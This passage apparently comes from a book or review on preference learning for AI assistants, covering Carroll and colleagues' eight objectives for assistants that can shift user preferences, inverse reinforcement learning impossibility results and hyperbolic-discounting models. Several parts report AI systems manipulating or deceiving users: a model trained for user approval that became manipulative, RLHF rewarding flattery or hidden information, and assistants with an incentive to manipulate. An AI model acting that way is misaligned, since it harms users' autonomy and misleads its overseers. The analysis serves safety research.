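| Derek's at the start | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Derek's at each moment | 0 | −90 | −90 |
| Derek's at the end | 0 | −90 | 90 |

Bob was safest with an assistant that served his initial preferences, but such an assistant makes Derek miserable for nine years. It also changes those preferences, because the only way to achieve what Derek wants is to turn him into someone who no longer wants it. Using the moment-by-moment total spares Derek this, although it led to Bob's conversion. An assistant that serves Derek's final preferences keeps him writing until the last year and then lets him stop, so that when he looks back he admires poets and approves of the nine years that made him miserable.

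### Looking less far ahead

An assistant that never planned more than two steps ahead would leave ordinary Bob alone. Carroll and colleagues prove a result that seems to favour such short horizons, for people who have two possible reward functions and cannot switch back. If the long-run average score after the switch is higher than the best available without it, an assistant that adds up moment-by-moment scores will cause the switch, provided it plans far enough ahead.

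But some influence raises the system's score immediately. Clickbait scores highly when the user opens it, then leaves him disappointed with the recommendations. A system that plans only one step ahead will always choose it, while one that plans further ahead can take the later disappointment into account. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. No single horizon length avoids both problems, because a long one lets the system plan slow manipulation and a short one leaves out damage that appears later.

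### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives an assistant could have. In the table, "ordinary" and "longing" refer to Bob and Derek as they are at the start.

| Objective | Whose preferences count | Bob | Derek | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each moment | Converts him | Leaves him alone | Rewards making the person easier to please |
| Final | The person's at the end | Converts him | Encourages him, then stops | Ignores everyone he was before |
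| Initial | The person's at the start | Leaves ordinary Bob alone | Encourages him | Locks preferences in, and can make the later person miserable |
| Natural shifts | Those he would have had without the assistant | Leaves him alone | Encourages him | Cannot aim to improve on how he would have developed, and can still cause unwanted change |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at each moment, provided that he develops as he would have without the assistant | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | May allow the assistant to do almost nothing |
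| Myopic | The person's now, for the next step only | Leaves ordinary Bob alone, but feeds a conspiracy theorist | May encourage him | Misses delayed harm, and makes the assistant less capable |
| Privileged | Those of one version, chosen in advance | Depends on the version | Encourages him if the longing version counts | Someone has to choose the version |
| ParetoUD | Those of every version he could become | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Often allows only inaction |

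Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, combines Pareto efficiency with unambiguous desirability. The assistant may follow a plan only if every version of the person rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the plans that pass, it picks one where no alternative would be better for one version without being worse for another. The assistant cannot turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, because ordinary Bob objects. The conspiracy theorist would score ten steps of inaction at −1,000, but his objection has no effect because doing nothing is always allowed.

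Several existing methods resemble one of these objectives, but none matches exactly. Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning are closest to the real-time objective, since each click reflects the user's state at that moment. Learning a reward function once and then training an assistant on it over long conversations comes close to the initial objective. A therapy chatbot trained this way for a man who endorses his own unhealthy thoughts might keep encouraging them when he would otherwise have begun to question them. In RLHF, raters judge an answer after reading it, which resembles the final objective and can reward the model for winning them over by flattery or by hiding information.

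*Targeted Manipulation & Deception* (Carroll, 2024) describes an experiment that demonstrates this incentive. Carroll and his colleagues took a safety-trained model and trained it further to get a thumbs-up from users. Its reward rose, but in rare cases it became manipulative. In one example, the model's memory noted that a user called Pedro was addicted to methamphetamine. The average reward would not have revealed such cases because they were rare.

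Three of the eight objectives also require a definition of doing nothing, but some systems always have to act. A feed, for example, has to show something. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues count showing ordinary news as inaction, and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary.

### The same numbers with a different story

In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Diana is lying on the couch, tired and scrolling through bad news. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, but she doesn't want it to. Once she has exercised, she feels energetic and is glad of the nudges, and she would want them even when she is tired again. Tired Diana scores a nudge at −100 and energetic Diana scores it at 100, the same scores the two Bobs give conspiracy theories.

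Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the AI system to leave Bob alone. No formula that uses only these numbers can produce both results, because the numbers are the same in both cases. Some people would disagree about Diana, since a trainer that overrules her may be paternalistic. But anyone who thinks the two cases differ has to rely on something other than the numbers, such as the fact that exercise is good for her or that the conspiracy theories are false.

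One reply is that the description is incomplete and should include anything relevant. Carroll and colleagues agree in principle but doubt that people could express all of it as scores. Their model also cannot directly represent what someone thinks of a change in herself. Diana might be happy to become energetic through exercise but not through a lie about her health. In the model, she can score the trainer's actions but not the change from one version of herself to another.

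Designers could write a separate rule for each of these cases, but a general-purpose assistant will face too many for that. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the assistant already knows every reward function a person could have and how each action would change the person. The eight objectives still conflict under that assumption, so better inference alone could not remove the conflict.

Some changes of belief that an AI brings about are unlike Bob's. Tomašev and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Costello and colleagues in which short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average, with effects that lasted at least two months. If Bob had already been a conspiracy theorist, an assistant that served his initial preferences would never have started such a conversation.

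### Telling a change of mind from a noisy answer

Carroll and colleagues invented Bob and Derek, so they know when their characters' preferences change. A real assistant sees only that someone has answered differently. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) studied such differences in *Moral Change or Noise?* by asking people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Each patient had eight listed features, including the number of dependent children, the years of life a transplant would add, past violent crimes and time on the waiting list.

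Participants took part in up to five sessions of 60 pairs each, over as long as two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so people wouldn't recognise them. The results cover the 404 people who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks. On average, they departed from their own usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when one patient was better on seven of the eight features.

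The noise model can produce these figures without anyone changing their mind, as it did for the canteen customer who preferred soup but took chips at 20 per cent of his lunches. Keswani and colleagues argue that the instability isn't just random, because people were less consistent when they found a pair difficult, used more of the features or took longer to decide. But the noise model also predicts more reversals when a decision is close, so the effect of difficulty is weak evidence against it.

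To look for real change, they fitted a simple model to each person's answers in each session, then measured how often the models from two sessions agreed about 10,000 new pairs, after correcting for agreement by chance. Such a comparison can show that someone now cares more about dependent children and less about time on the waiting list. But models fitted to only 60 noisy answers will disagree a little even when nothing has changed. If noise were the only cause, the model from the first session should agree as well with the model from the fifth as with the one from the second. Instead, agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, although the correlation was only −0.12.

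Keswani and colleagues split participants at the midpoint of each measure, which gave four groups:

| Answers to repeated pairs | Models from different sessions | People | Pattern over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied increasingly on a few features |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Also relied on fewer features, after starting with more |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept using many features in much the same way |
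| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Kept using many features, but changed their relative importance |

Models trained on each person's own answers made errors 16 percentage points more often for people who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both. The gap was 5 points with GPT-2, an older language model that the researchers trained on everyone's pooled answers, but GPT-2 was less accurate for all four groups. Some of the gap is unavoidable, because nobody can reliably predict an answer that is partly random. For people who were unstable on both measures, predictions also got worse the further ahead they were, which is better evidence of change. This decline was statistically significant for models trained on three of the four sessions tested, and narrowly missed significance for the fourth. Noise at a constant level would not cause it, but growing carelessness could.

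It is also hard to tell why some people came to rely on fewer features. An assistant should learn from their later answers if they had worked out what matters to them, but from their earlier answers if they had got tired and stopped reading the other features. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone don't show why an individual changed, and suggest asking people for their reasons. An assistant could also show people their contradictory answers and ask which they stand by.

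The participants were lay people making hypothetical decisions, and only about a third of those who passed the attention checks completed enough sessions to be included. People can tire of a task or learn it in two weeks, but a change like the nobleman's is unlikely in that time. Nobody was trying to influence the participants either, so the study provides little evidence about how an assistant could recognise a change it had caused.

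### Assistants that update their picture of the user

Tomašev and colleagues (July 2026) model a whole society in which everyone has a personal assistant. A user has values $V$, the assistant has a picture of them, $M$, and $E$ stands for the values that would serve the user best in current social conditions. Without the effects of other people and random exploration, their equations are

$$
\begin{aligned}
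M(t+1) &= M(t)+\lambda\,[V(t)-M(t)],\\
V(t+1) &= V(t)+\alpha\,[M(t)-V(t)]+w\,[E(t)-V(t)].
\end{aligned}
$$

The assistant updates its estimate of the user's preferences at rate $\lambda$, and the user learns from experience at rate $w$. The assistant also pulls her preferences towards its estimate with strength $\alpha$. Because the estimate is based on her past, this pull slows the change in her preferences.

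Suppose $w=0.1$ and $\alpha=0.3$, and conditions change once. If the assistant never updates its picture, the user moves only $w/(w+\alpha)$, or a quarter, of the way to the values that would now suit her, and stays there. If it does update, she gets all the way eventually. If conditions change steadily by $v$ per step, she ends up behind them by

$$\frac{v}{w}\left(1+\frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right).$$

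With $\lambda=0.3$, she is twice as far behind as she would be without an assistant, and with $\lambda=0.03$ she is eleven times as far behind. In simulations of the full model, Tomašev and colleagues likewise find that assistants with strong, static alignment can lock in values that no longer suit people's circumstances, and that more adaptive assistants reduce this risk.

They also describe a "trust trap". People in the model use an assistant more when its picture of their values is accurate, whether or not those values suit the world around them. A user and an assistant can therefore agree while both fail to keep up with changes in the world, and the user will have no reason to use the assistant less.

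The model contains no data about real users, and it assumes an answer to the question that troubled Carroll and colleagues, since $E$ defines which values are best for a person. In a society of landowners, the young nobleman's socialism would count as a failure to adapt. Tomašev and colleagues say they are making no ethical claim and that resisting a social trend can be a moral duty. The single number $\alpha$ represents both how closely an assistant follows its picture of the user and how much it influences her, so the model cannot represent an assistant that serves her faithfully without influencing her. Fast updating doesn't help Bob either, because an assistant that adapted quickly would follow him into conspiracy theories as readily as out of them.

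### Limits on how an assistant may change someone

Kanwal and Tran object that ParetoUD would probably recommend doing nothing in most real situations. They argue that AI systems can't avoid influencing people's preferences, so designers should decide which kinds of influence to allow. In their framework, an assistant tries to improve the user's well-being within five constraints. It should:

- avoid setting her immediate wants against her goals and values
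- leave her, at the end, without serious objections to what happened
- limit how much and how fast it changes her preferences
- avoid making her factual beliefs less accurate
- keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants

The constraint on factual beliefs distinguishes Bob from Diana, at least if the conspiracy theories are false, because it uses information that the scores leave out. It would not help the nobleman's wife, since Kanwal and Tran exclude moral disagreements from it. The constraint on later objections is weaker. Bob's case meets it because he ends up pleased to be a conspiracy theorist. Derek would object while he was still a poet, but an assistant could meet the constraint by letting him lapse just before the end.

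To limit influence, Kanwal and Tran compare the person's expected preferences at each step with those she would have had under some baseline, such as no intervention or, for an educational assistant, a human tutor. They cap both the difference at any one step and the sum of the differences over all steps. A lasting change adds more to the sum than a brief one of the same size. If a trainer gave Diana a slight but permanent liking for exercise, a shift of 1 at each of ten steps, the sum would rise by 10. A shift of 5 that vanished after one step would add 5, although it might do more harm while it lasted.

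Kanwal and Tran have not tested their framework on people. They leave open how to measure the distance between two sets of preferences, how strict each limit should be and which baseline to use. A baseline of no intervention may be suitable for preventing manipulation, but they accept that it is inadequate when someone's existing preferences are a product of addiction or discrimination. A strict limit on influence would then protect the addiction as well.

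## What observed choices cannot settle

A systematic error goes in one direction and persists, and more data lead a learner further astray. Often the person also regrets the error or tries to prevent it. People who skip the gym, put off a paper or keep smoking show these signs more clearly than people whose values have changed:

| Case | Direction | Persistence | Do more data mislead? | Regret or prevention |
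|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gym member | Goes home | Month after month | Yes | Some accept penalties for not going |
| Alice and her paper | Waits | Until the last day | Until the last day | Some people set themselves deadlines |
| Smoker | Smokes | For years | Yes | Most want to quit, but few will risk a deposit |
| App user | Stays on too long | Daily, partly from habit | Yes | Most use a time limit if they have one |
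| Nobleman | Keeps his land | From middle age | Only if his younger self was right | Only by his younger self |
| Man whom an assistant has converted to conspiracy theories | Wants more of them | While the assistant supplies them | Only if his ordinary self was right | Only by his ordinary self |

The gym member planned to exercise, Alice cared about her paper, and most smokers say they want to stop. These people object to their own behaviour, at least some of the time. The nobleman and the conspiracy theorist don't object to theirs. Only a different self of each does, so whether a learner is mistaken about what they want depends on which self's preferences count.

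Regret and prevention are the best evidence of an error, as they were for the canteen customer, but regret is also behaviour that a learner has to interpret. If Bob, the long-term smoker, says at breakfast that he wants to quit and lights a cigarette in the evening, the learner needs a reason to treat the remark as better evidence of what he wants than the cigarette. Observing him for longer might provide one.

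### Knowing everything a person would do

Christiano imagines a learner with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of experiences. Bob's table would list what he does when a friend offers him a cigarette, what he tells his doctor, and whether a year of persuasion would get him to accept treatment. The learner has to use the table to find any reasonable approximation of what Bob wants. Christiano calls this the easy version of the problem because no real learner would know so much, but he considers it far from solved. He thinks it would be hard even if the person were imaginary and made fairly simple decisions in a toy universe.

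The table does not mark any of its entries as mistakes. It already predicts Bob's choices perfectly, but an assistant that copied it would buy cigarettes whenever Bob would. To do better, the assistant would have to disregard some entries, and disregarding the right ones would not make its predictions more accurate. Christiano doubts that describing how people fall short of their goals is any easier than describing human behaviour completely. Asking what the brain is optimising does not help either, because the most likely answer is reproductive success.

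He accepts that a simple error model can work for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, where people are close to rational. He does not expect it to work for designing a city or running a company.

Economists face the same difficulty when they ask whether a policy would make people better off. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark, which has long had some of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax had varied too little for past sales to show directly what a lower one would do. Researchers therefore estimated what car owners want and predicted that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would benefit most citizens. Their method treats purchases as evidence of what buyers want. If many people buy cars on impulse, the same sales could support a different conclusion about who would benefit.

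### Three explanations of one smoker

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) stated this worry as a theorem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model a person as a reward function, $R$, and a planner, $p$, which is any rule that turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's skill and biases. If $\pi$ is what Bob does in every possible situation, then any pair with $p(R)=\pi$ explains his behaviour.

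Suppose that Bob smokes at every opportunity. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Reward for smoking | Reward for abstaining | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| He likes smoking and plans well | 1 | 0 | Chooses the highest reward |
| He hates smoking and plans to get what he hates | −1 | 0 | Chooses the lowest reward |
| He has no preferences and simply smokes | 0 | 0 | Smokes whatever the rewards are |

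More observation cannot separate these explanations, because they predict the same behaviour in every situation. A planner that ignores rewards would produce Bob's behaviour even if he valued health or poetry above everything else, so his behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function. An assistant cannot guarantee a small loss by acting cautiously either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result which implies that, whatever the assistant does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest possible loss.

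The ambiguity between planner and reward can remain no matter how many environments we observe Bob in. Other ambiguities in IRL are milder. Multiplying all of Bob's rewards by ten would not change what he prefers, and if he were a perfect planner, watching him in enough different environments would remove most other doubts about his rewards.

A learner that prefers simpler explanations has little reason to reject any of those in the table, because each is almost as simple as the simplest one possible. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward function. In the simplest explanation of Bob, whatever it is, applying the planner to the reward function gives his behaviour. A little more code can turn that behaviour into a planner that always produces it, and add a reward function that is zero everywhere.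 If the simplest explanation takes a million bits and the extra code takes 200, then "he has no preferences and simply smokes" takes at most 1,000,200. Similar code produces the other two explanations in the table by attaching a reward of 1 or −1 to whatever Bob does.

An explanation that most people would find sensible is probably longer. Perhaps Bob values his health, but cravings overwhelm him in certain places. A full account would specify which cues trigger the cravings and how strongly, and describe all his other biases in the same detail. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, with a stronger effect for chocolate than for wine. They argue that judgements about such biases add information that the behaviour does not contain. For example, people from different cultures explain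 the same act differently, and one person may change his mind about which choice was rational.

Suppose the sensible explanation is 100 bits longer than the others. A learner that halves an explanation's prior probability for each extra bit starts with odds of about $10^{30}$ to 1 against it. No observation can change those odds, because all the explanations predict Bob's behaviour perfectly.

Simplicity also does little to separate a sensible explanation from its mirror image. In the mirror image, all the rewards are reversed, so that Bob wants to be ill, and the planner $-p$ reverses any reward function before acting on it. The two reversals cancel, since $(-p)(-R)=p(R)$, and his behaviour stays the same. The sensible explanation may be slightly shorter. If the reversals take ten bits to describe, it starts with odds of about 1,000 to 1 in its favour. But these odds depend on the programming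 language used to measure length, and another language could favour the mirror image.

The theorem assumes that the learner knows all of Bob's behaviour and everything about his environment, which is more than a real learner would know. It also assumes a "reasonable" programming language, in which the steps above take little code. "Reasonable" has no agreed definition, and someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the single character 0. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, in a reasonable language, the three explanations in the table are among the simplest, but they only conjecture that the sensible one is not. If the conjecture is false, simplicity would neither count against the sensible explanation nor identify it.

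The theorem covers only behaviour, so evidence about a person's internal reasoning might help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a strong hand who matches a confident opponent's bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to him, want him to win, and have judged from his confidence that he will. These desires are exact opposites in this hand, but either would lead her to match the bet. Someone who could follow her reasoning would see whether she relied on the cards or on his manner. To follow it from her brain activity, they would first have to know which activity represents the cards and which represents his confidence.

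People routinely judge each other's wants and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and how they go wrong, and that these assumptions do not come from observation. They call these assumptions normative and compare the theorem to David Hume's argument that what ought to be never follows from what is. Any method that infers biases and preferences together must include some normative assumptions.

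An assistant also needs such assumptions to recognise when it is manipulating someone. If it changes a man's behaviour, he may now want something new and pursue it well, or he may still want what he always wanted but no longer be able to pursue it. Armstrong and Mindermann show that an assistant that is slightly unsure which is true may have a reason to manipulate him. Suppose his life is worth 10 if the assistant leaves him alone. If the assistant instead gives him a craving that is very easy to satisfy, his life is worth 100 if the craving counts as what he wants, but only 5 by his original wants. Manipulation then has the higher expected value if the assistant thinks there is more than about a 5 per cent chance that the craving counts.

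### Observers who can intervene

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that observed choices may not be enough even if a learner has to consider only one simple bias, rather than every conceivable planner, as Armstrong and Mindermann allow. Suppose a man can take either of two headache remedies, which work 60 and 40 per cent of the time. He notices every success but mistakes half the failures for successes, so the remedies seem to him to work 80 and 70 per cent of the time. On each occasion, his probability of choosing a remedy equals the probability he gives to its being the better one.

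An unbiased man who starts with the same beliefs as the biased man, and whose remedies really do work 80 and 70 per cent of the time, will always be exactly as likely as the biased man to choose each remedy. An observer who sees which remedies the two men take, but not the results, can only guess which man is biased.

An observer who can interfere may be able to detect some biases. Suppose the man has confirmation bias, so that the surer he is of a remedy, the more readily he dismisses its failures. He may settle on the worse remedy and never abandon it. If the observer makes the remedy fail many times in a row, an unbiased man will lose faith in it, while the biased man will probably keep taking it. Biechy and colleagues calculate how many failures are enough if the man was confident in the remedy to begin with. The test does not work for every bias, because a man who overlooks some successes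 but recognises every failure would respond to the forced failures as an unbiased man would.

A successful test of this kind reveals only a false belief about the world. Even if Bob knows exactly what cigarettes do to him, the observer still has to work out whether he wants to smoke.

### A known bias can still hide the reward

A learner may know exactly how someone's planning goes wrong and still be unable to infer enough about what he wants. Skalse and Abate prove this for people who do not discount exponentially. Suppose Tom is naive and discounts hyperbolically with $k=1$. Going to the dentist today would cost him 10 in pain and bring a benefit of 18 one period later, so at the moment of choice it is worth

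$$-10+\frac{18}{2}=-1.$$

After discounting, the visit is worth −1 to Tom, so with softmax noise and a reliability of 1, he goes 27 per cent of the time. Another man would lose 1 by going and gain nothing later, so he goes equally often. A consistent planner who gave the future full weight would send Tom to the dentist, for a gain of 8, and keep the other man at home. The learner cannot distinguish the two men by their choices, even if it is given the discount function and the amount of noise.

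Letting the two men book one period ahead distinguishes them only if the learner assumes something about rewards, for example that booking has no value in itself. When booking, Tom values the visit at $-10/2+18/3=1$, so he has a reason to book. The other man has no such reason unless he enjoys having booked. If that satisfaction is worth 1 to him, he will book and skip the visit just as often as Tom, like the imagined gym member who enjoys being a member and dislikes exercise.

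The general result holds under two conditions. First, the task must end within a fixed number of steps and include at least one situation that the person's actions make more or less likely, which is true of nearly any task. Second, the person must weight the next step, relative to the present, differently from the consistent planner. Tom's relative weight is one half. When both conditions hold, whatever his true reward function is, another would lead him to behave identically but would call for a different consistent plan.

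A planner who halves a reward's value with every period of delay does not meet the second condition, because Tom also halves it for the first period. Skalse and Abate prove a weaker result for such planners. If the two discount functions differ at any delay the task could involve, the same ambiguity arises in at least some environments.

The ambiguity arises whenever an assistant plans with a different discount function from the person it observes, even if both are exponential. For a noisy exponential discounter, the assistant can use her own discount function and find her best plan from her behaviour. Under Tom's own discount function, going is better when he books, but staying at home is better when the time comes, so an assistant that plans consistently for him must use a different one.

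### Ninety-nine days of study

In practice, learners have limited data and usually choose the explanation that predicts best. An example from Steinhardt and Evans shows how this can favour the wrong values. Suppose a woman studies for 99 boring days and takes an exam on day 100. One explanation is that she enjoys studying. It gives a 99 per cent probability to her studying on each of the 99 days, but only 1 per cent to her taking the exam. Another explanation is that she wants to pass, which is correct, but it overestimates how often she will take a day off. It gives 90 per cent to what she does on each of the hundred days, including the exam. The first explanation predicts the hundred days better overall, although it is wrong about what she wants.

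The learner that models her as enjoying studying assigns the whole record a probability of $0.99^{99}\times0.01$, or about 0.0037. The other learner, which models her goal correctly, assigns it $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.000027. The record therefore favours the wrong explanation by about 140 to 1. To match the first learner, the second would have to assign a probability of nearly 95 per cent to what she does each day. An assistant that relied on the wrong explanation would find her something else to study on day 101.

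The data that companies collect often make this problem worse. Much of it consists of short records of many people, and a random day from her hundred would almost certainly be a day of study. Some companies follow the same person for years, but mostly online, so they may record that she reads course notes but not that she passes the exam or gets a job as a result.

The details of her work might reveal the goal, for instance if she studies only topics that are on the exam. Steinhardt and Evans find this objection reasonable but reply that a model closer to the truth does not always predict better. For example, programs that represented grammar were worse at predicting the next word of a sentence than programs that treated the sentence as a string of words. They suggest giving extra weight to the predictions most closely tied to what someone wants, such as whether she takes the exam. To do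 that, a designer already needs some idea of what she wants.

More varied observations would settle this case. If the exam were cancelled and she stopped studying, the learner could infer that she had not been studying for pleasure. No observation could distinguish between the three explanations of Bob's behaviour in this way.

### How much a slightly wrong model matters

Since every model of a person is somewhat wrong, it matters whether a small error in the model leads to a small error in the inferred reward function. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses two standards to judge an inferred reward function. The weaker one requires it to have the same best courses of action as the true reward function, and the stronger one requires it to rank all courses of action in the same order.

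The noise model meets the weaker standard for anyone who takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. It meets the stronger standard only if the learner's sole mistake is the value of $\beta$. If Bob wants to quit but smokes every day, he chooses the worse action most often, so neither guarantee covers him. If the learner is wrong about the discount factor or about where actions lead, the noise model fails both standards.

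Under these standards, a near miss counts as a complete failure. Skalse and Abate initially presumed that an almost correct discount factor would lead to similar plans. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they later measured errors on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that two reward functions rank all courses of action identically. They prove that however close the assumed discount factor is to the true one, a learner cannot guarantee an error below 0.5, which they consider very large.

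Suppose, for example, that a dental visit hurts a man by 1 and later benefits him by 2, and that he discounts exponentially with a factor of 0.9. The visit is worth $-1+0.9\times2=0.8$ to him. A learner that assumes a factor of 0.91 could infer a pain of 909.2 and a benefit of 1,000, which also make the visit worth 0.8. An assistant that combined these inferred values with the correct factor would value the visit at −9.2 and advise him not to go. The learner could also have inferred something close to the truth, since the theorem shows only that the man's behaviour does not guarantee that it will.

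Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They also prove a worst case. When actions are continuous, such as how hard to press a pedal, a person may behave almost exactly as the model predicts and still lead the learner to a badly wrong reward function. But their construction distorts the person's behaviour at precisely the actions the learner observed, which they think is unlikely to happen in practice. Under two further assumptions, they prove that

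$$\text{average squared error in the reward} \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\times\text{error in the model},$$

where the error in the model is the average gap between the person's choice probabilities and those the model predicts for someone with the same rewards. Halving the error in the model then halves the limit on the error in the reward.

They assume that a single reward function fits the data best, and that the person's choices respond smoothly to rewards. For example, if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, raising the reward for chocolate must not make her switch to vanilla. The number $c$ must be above zero, and it is larger when her choices reveal more about the reward.

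A procrastinator can violate the assumption about smooth responses. As long as the task seemed worth doing tomorrow, the naive person with nine days to do it preferred working tomorrow to today by the same margin, whatever the size of the reward. We therefore cannot infer the size of the reward from how long she waited. No value of $c$ above zero fits, and the formula sets no limit on the error.

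The limit can also be very loose. Hong and colleagues give a formula for it when people are more short-sighted than the learner assumes. If someone has five possible actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.8, and the learner assumes 0.9, the formula gives a limit of 50 on the model's error. On the same scale, the error is about 0.26 when someone picks the better of two options 73 per cent of the time and the model predicts 95 per cent.

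Their tests were more encouraging. They simulated people with various biases who crossed a grid containing a goal, a smaller reward and lava, or landed a spacecraft in a video game. Small errors in the model of the person led to small errors in the inferred reward. They then trained a program to imitate ten real players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the landing pad. The inferred reward became more accurate as the learner's model came closer to the players' behaviour. But in every test the learner had to infer only one number, such as the position of the landing pad. The short-sighted people in the simulations also discounted exponentially, so they never changed their minds about a plan.

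Skalse and Abate object to measuring error by the squared distance between reward functions. If one canteen customer values soup at 0.01 and chips at −0.01, and another has these values swapped, the distance is small although their preferences are opposite. Skalse and Abate also point out that several reward functions usually fit the data equally well, and that Hong and colleagues do not establish whether the assumption about smooth responses usually holds. Hong and colleagues list these points among their limitations, and give a simple navigation task in which the assumption fails.

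The two sets of results are compatible. Skalse and Abate allow almost any reward function and ask what a learner can guarantee. Hong and colleagues restrict the candidates until behaviour can identify one, and ask how large the error is on average. Skalse and Abate accept that such a restriction might remove their worst cases, but the true reward function has to be among the remaining candidates, which is easier to ensure for a landing game than for a person's life. Even outside the worst case, a wrong model can do harm. In the simulations by Chan and colleagues, wrongly assuming the noise model did far more damage than the differences between one bias and another.

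Hong and colleagues conclude that better models of people will lead to better inferences about what they want, but calculating a model's error requires knowing the person's true reward function. Hong and colleagues knew it because they had chosen where to put the landing pad. Nobody knows Bob's reward function, so we can't tell whether a model of him as a good planner has no error, because he likes smoking, or is wrong every time he smokes, because he hates it.

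## Inferring the bias and the preference together

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem rules out inferring both a person's wants and her mistakes from behaviour alone, so a learner has to assume something about the mistakes people make. It might assume that people either plan consistently or discount hyperbolically. Or it might assume only that a person plans in much the same way on similar tasks. The first assumption is more specific, so it lets the learner draw conclusions from very little behaviour, but it is also more likely to be false.

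### Two walks to lunch

Evans and colleagues applied a specific assumption to a small example, a neighbourhood with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. A naive walker takes the shortest route to the café, which passes the farther doughnut branch, and ends up eating at the doughnut shop instead. A sophisticated walker, Beth, takes a longer route that avoids that branch and reaches the café.

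The naive walker's route is poor whatever he prefers. If he wanted a doughnut, the other doughnut shop was nearer, and if he wanted the café, he should have kept walking. Hyperbolic discounting can explain his route if doughnuts are rewarding immediately and the café's reward comes mostly later. Evans and colleagues therefore give each restaurant one utility on arrival and a second utility one time step later.

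Suppose a doughnut is worth 8 on arrival and −6 a step later, while the café is worth nothing on arrival and 12 a step later. The near doughnut branch is 3 steps from the start and the far one is 4. The café is 6 steps away by the short route and 8 by the detour. With $k=1$, the discounted values are:

| Where the walker is | Near doughnut branch | Far doughnut branch | Café, short route | Café, detour |
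|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| At the far branch's door | | 5 | 3 | |

The naive walker sets out for the café by the short route because that option has the highest value at the start, 1.5. At the door of the far branch, the doughnut is worth 5 and the café 3, so he goes in. Beth foresees that she would do the same. For her, the short route is worth 0.6 because it ends in a doughnut, so she takes the detour, which is worth 1.2. If there were no detour, she would go straight to the near branch.

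### One equation for both walkers

Evans and colleagues describe both walkers with the same equation. The value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, when that action lies $d$ steps in the future, is

$$\mathrm{EU}_{s,d}[a]=\frac{U(s,a)}{1+kd}+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{EU}_{s',d+1}[a']\big].$$

The first term is the action's own utility, discounted for the delay. The second is the expected value of the next action, $a'$, in the next state, $s'$, which is one step further off. The walker then applies the softmax formula to these values, with $\alpha$ measuring reliability.

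When someone actually acts, $d$ is zero. The two types differ only in how they predict $a'$. The naive walker sets the delay to $d+1$, as if his later self would still weigh the doughnut from a distance. Beth sets the delay to zero, because the doughnut will be immediate once she is at the door.

The learner has five unknowns: the utilities $U$, the discount rate $k$, the person's type $Y$ (consistent, naive or sophisticated), her beliefs $p$ about which shops are open, and her reliability $\alpha$. It considers a grid of possible values for each, treats them all as equally likely at first, and calculates how probable the observed walk is under every combination:

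$$P(U,k,Y,p,\alpha\mid\text{walk})\;\propto\;P(\text{walk}\mid U,k,Y,p,\alpha)\,P(U,k,Y,p,\alpha).$$

The result shows which preferences are consistent with which discount rates. In the example above, a perfectly reliable naive walker with $k=1$ must value the café at more than 6.4, or he would have gone to the near doughnut branch. He must also value it at less than 20, or he would have resisted the doughnuts at the door. With $k=3$, the range is about 7.4 to 65. A learner that observed his walk could therefore infer a café value of 50 only if it also inferred steep discounting. Beth's detour gives similar ranges, since she wouldn't need it if she valued the café enough to walk past the doughnuts.

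A false belief could also explain Beth's detour, which takes her past the noodle shop. In one version of the example the shop is closed, so she may have wanted noodles, found it shut and settled for the café. Her route suggests that she likes noodles if she thought the shop was open, but it is no evidence either way if she knew it was closed. The learner keeps both possibilities, weighted by how well each explains the walk.

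### What people made of the walks

Evans and colleagues had no real walkers whose preferences they could check, so they asked people to explain the same walks, assuming that people are good at judging what others want in familiar situations.

In their first experiment, 120 people saw either the naive walk or Beth's detour, after seeing two earlier walks in which the same person seemed to prefer the café. They also knew that the person had accurate information about the shops. They rated four explanations from 1 to 3. Giving in to temptation scored highest for the naive walk and avoiding temptation scored highest for the detour, above a wish for variety, a taste for long walks and a simple preference for doughnuts.

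In the second experiment, participants had no earlier walks to go on and did not know what the walker believed. Thirty-one people explained the naive walk in their own words and 40 explained the detour. Some mentioned temptation, but false beliefs and ordinary preferences were more common explanations. For example, the walker might not have known about the near doughnut branch, or might have liked the other one better. The model also ranked these explanations above time inconsistency, because temptation produces either walk only if the utilities fall within a fairly narrow range. A single walk was therefore weak evidence of a bias.

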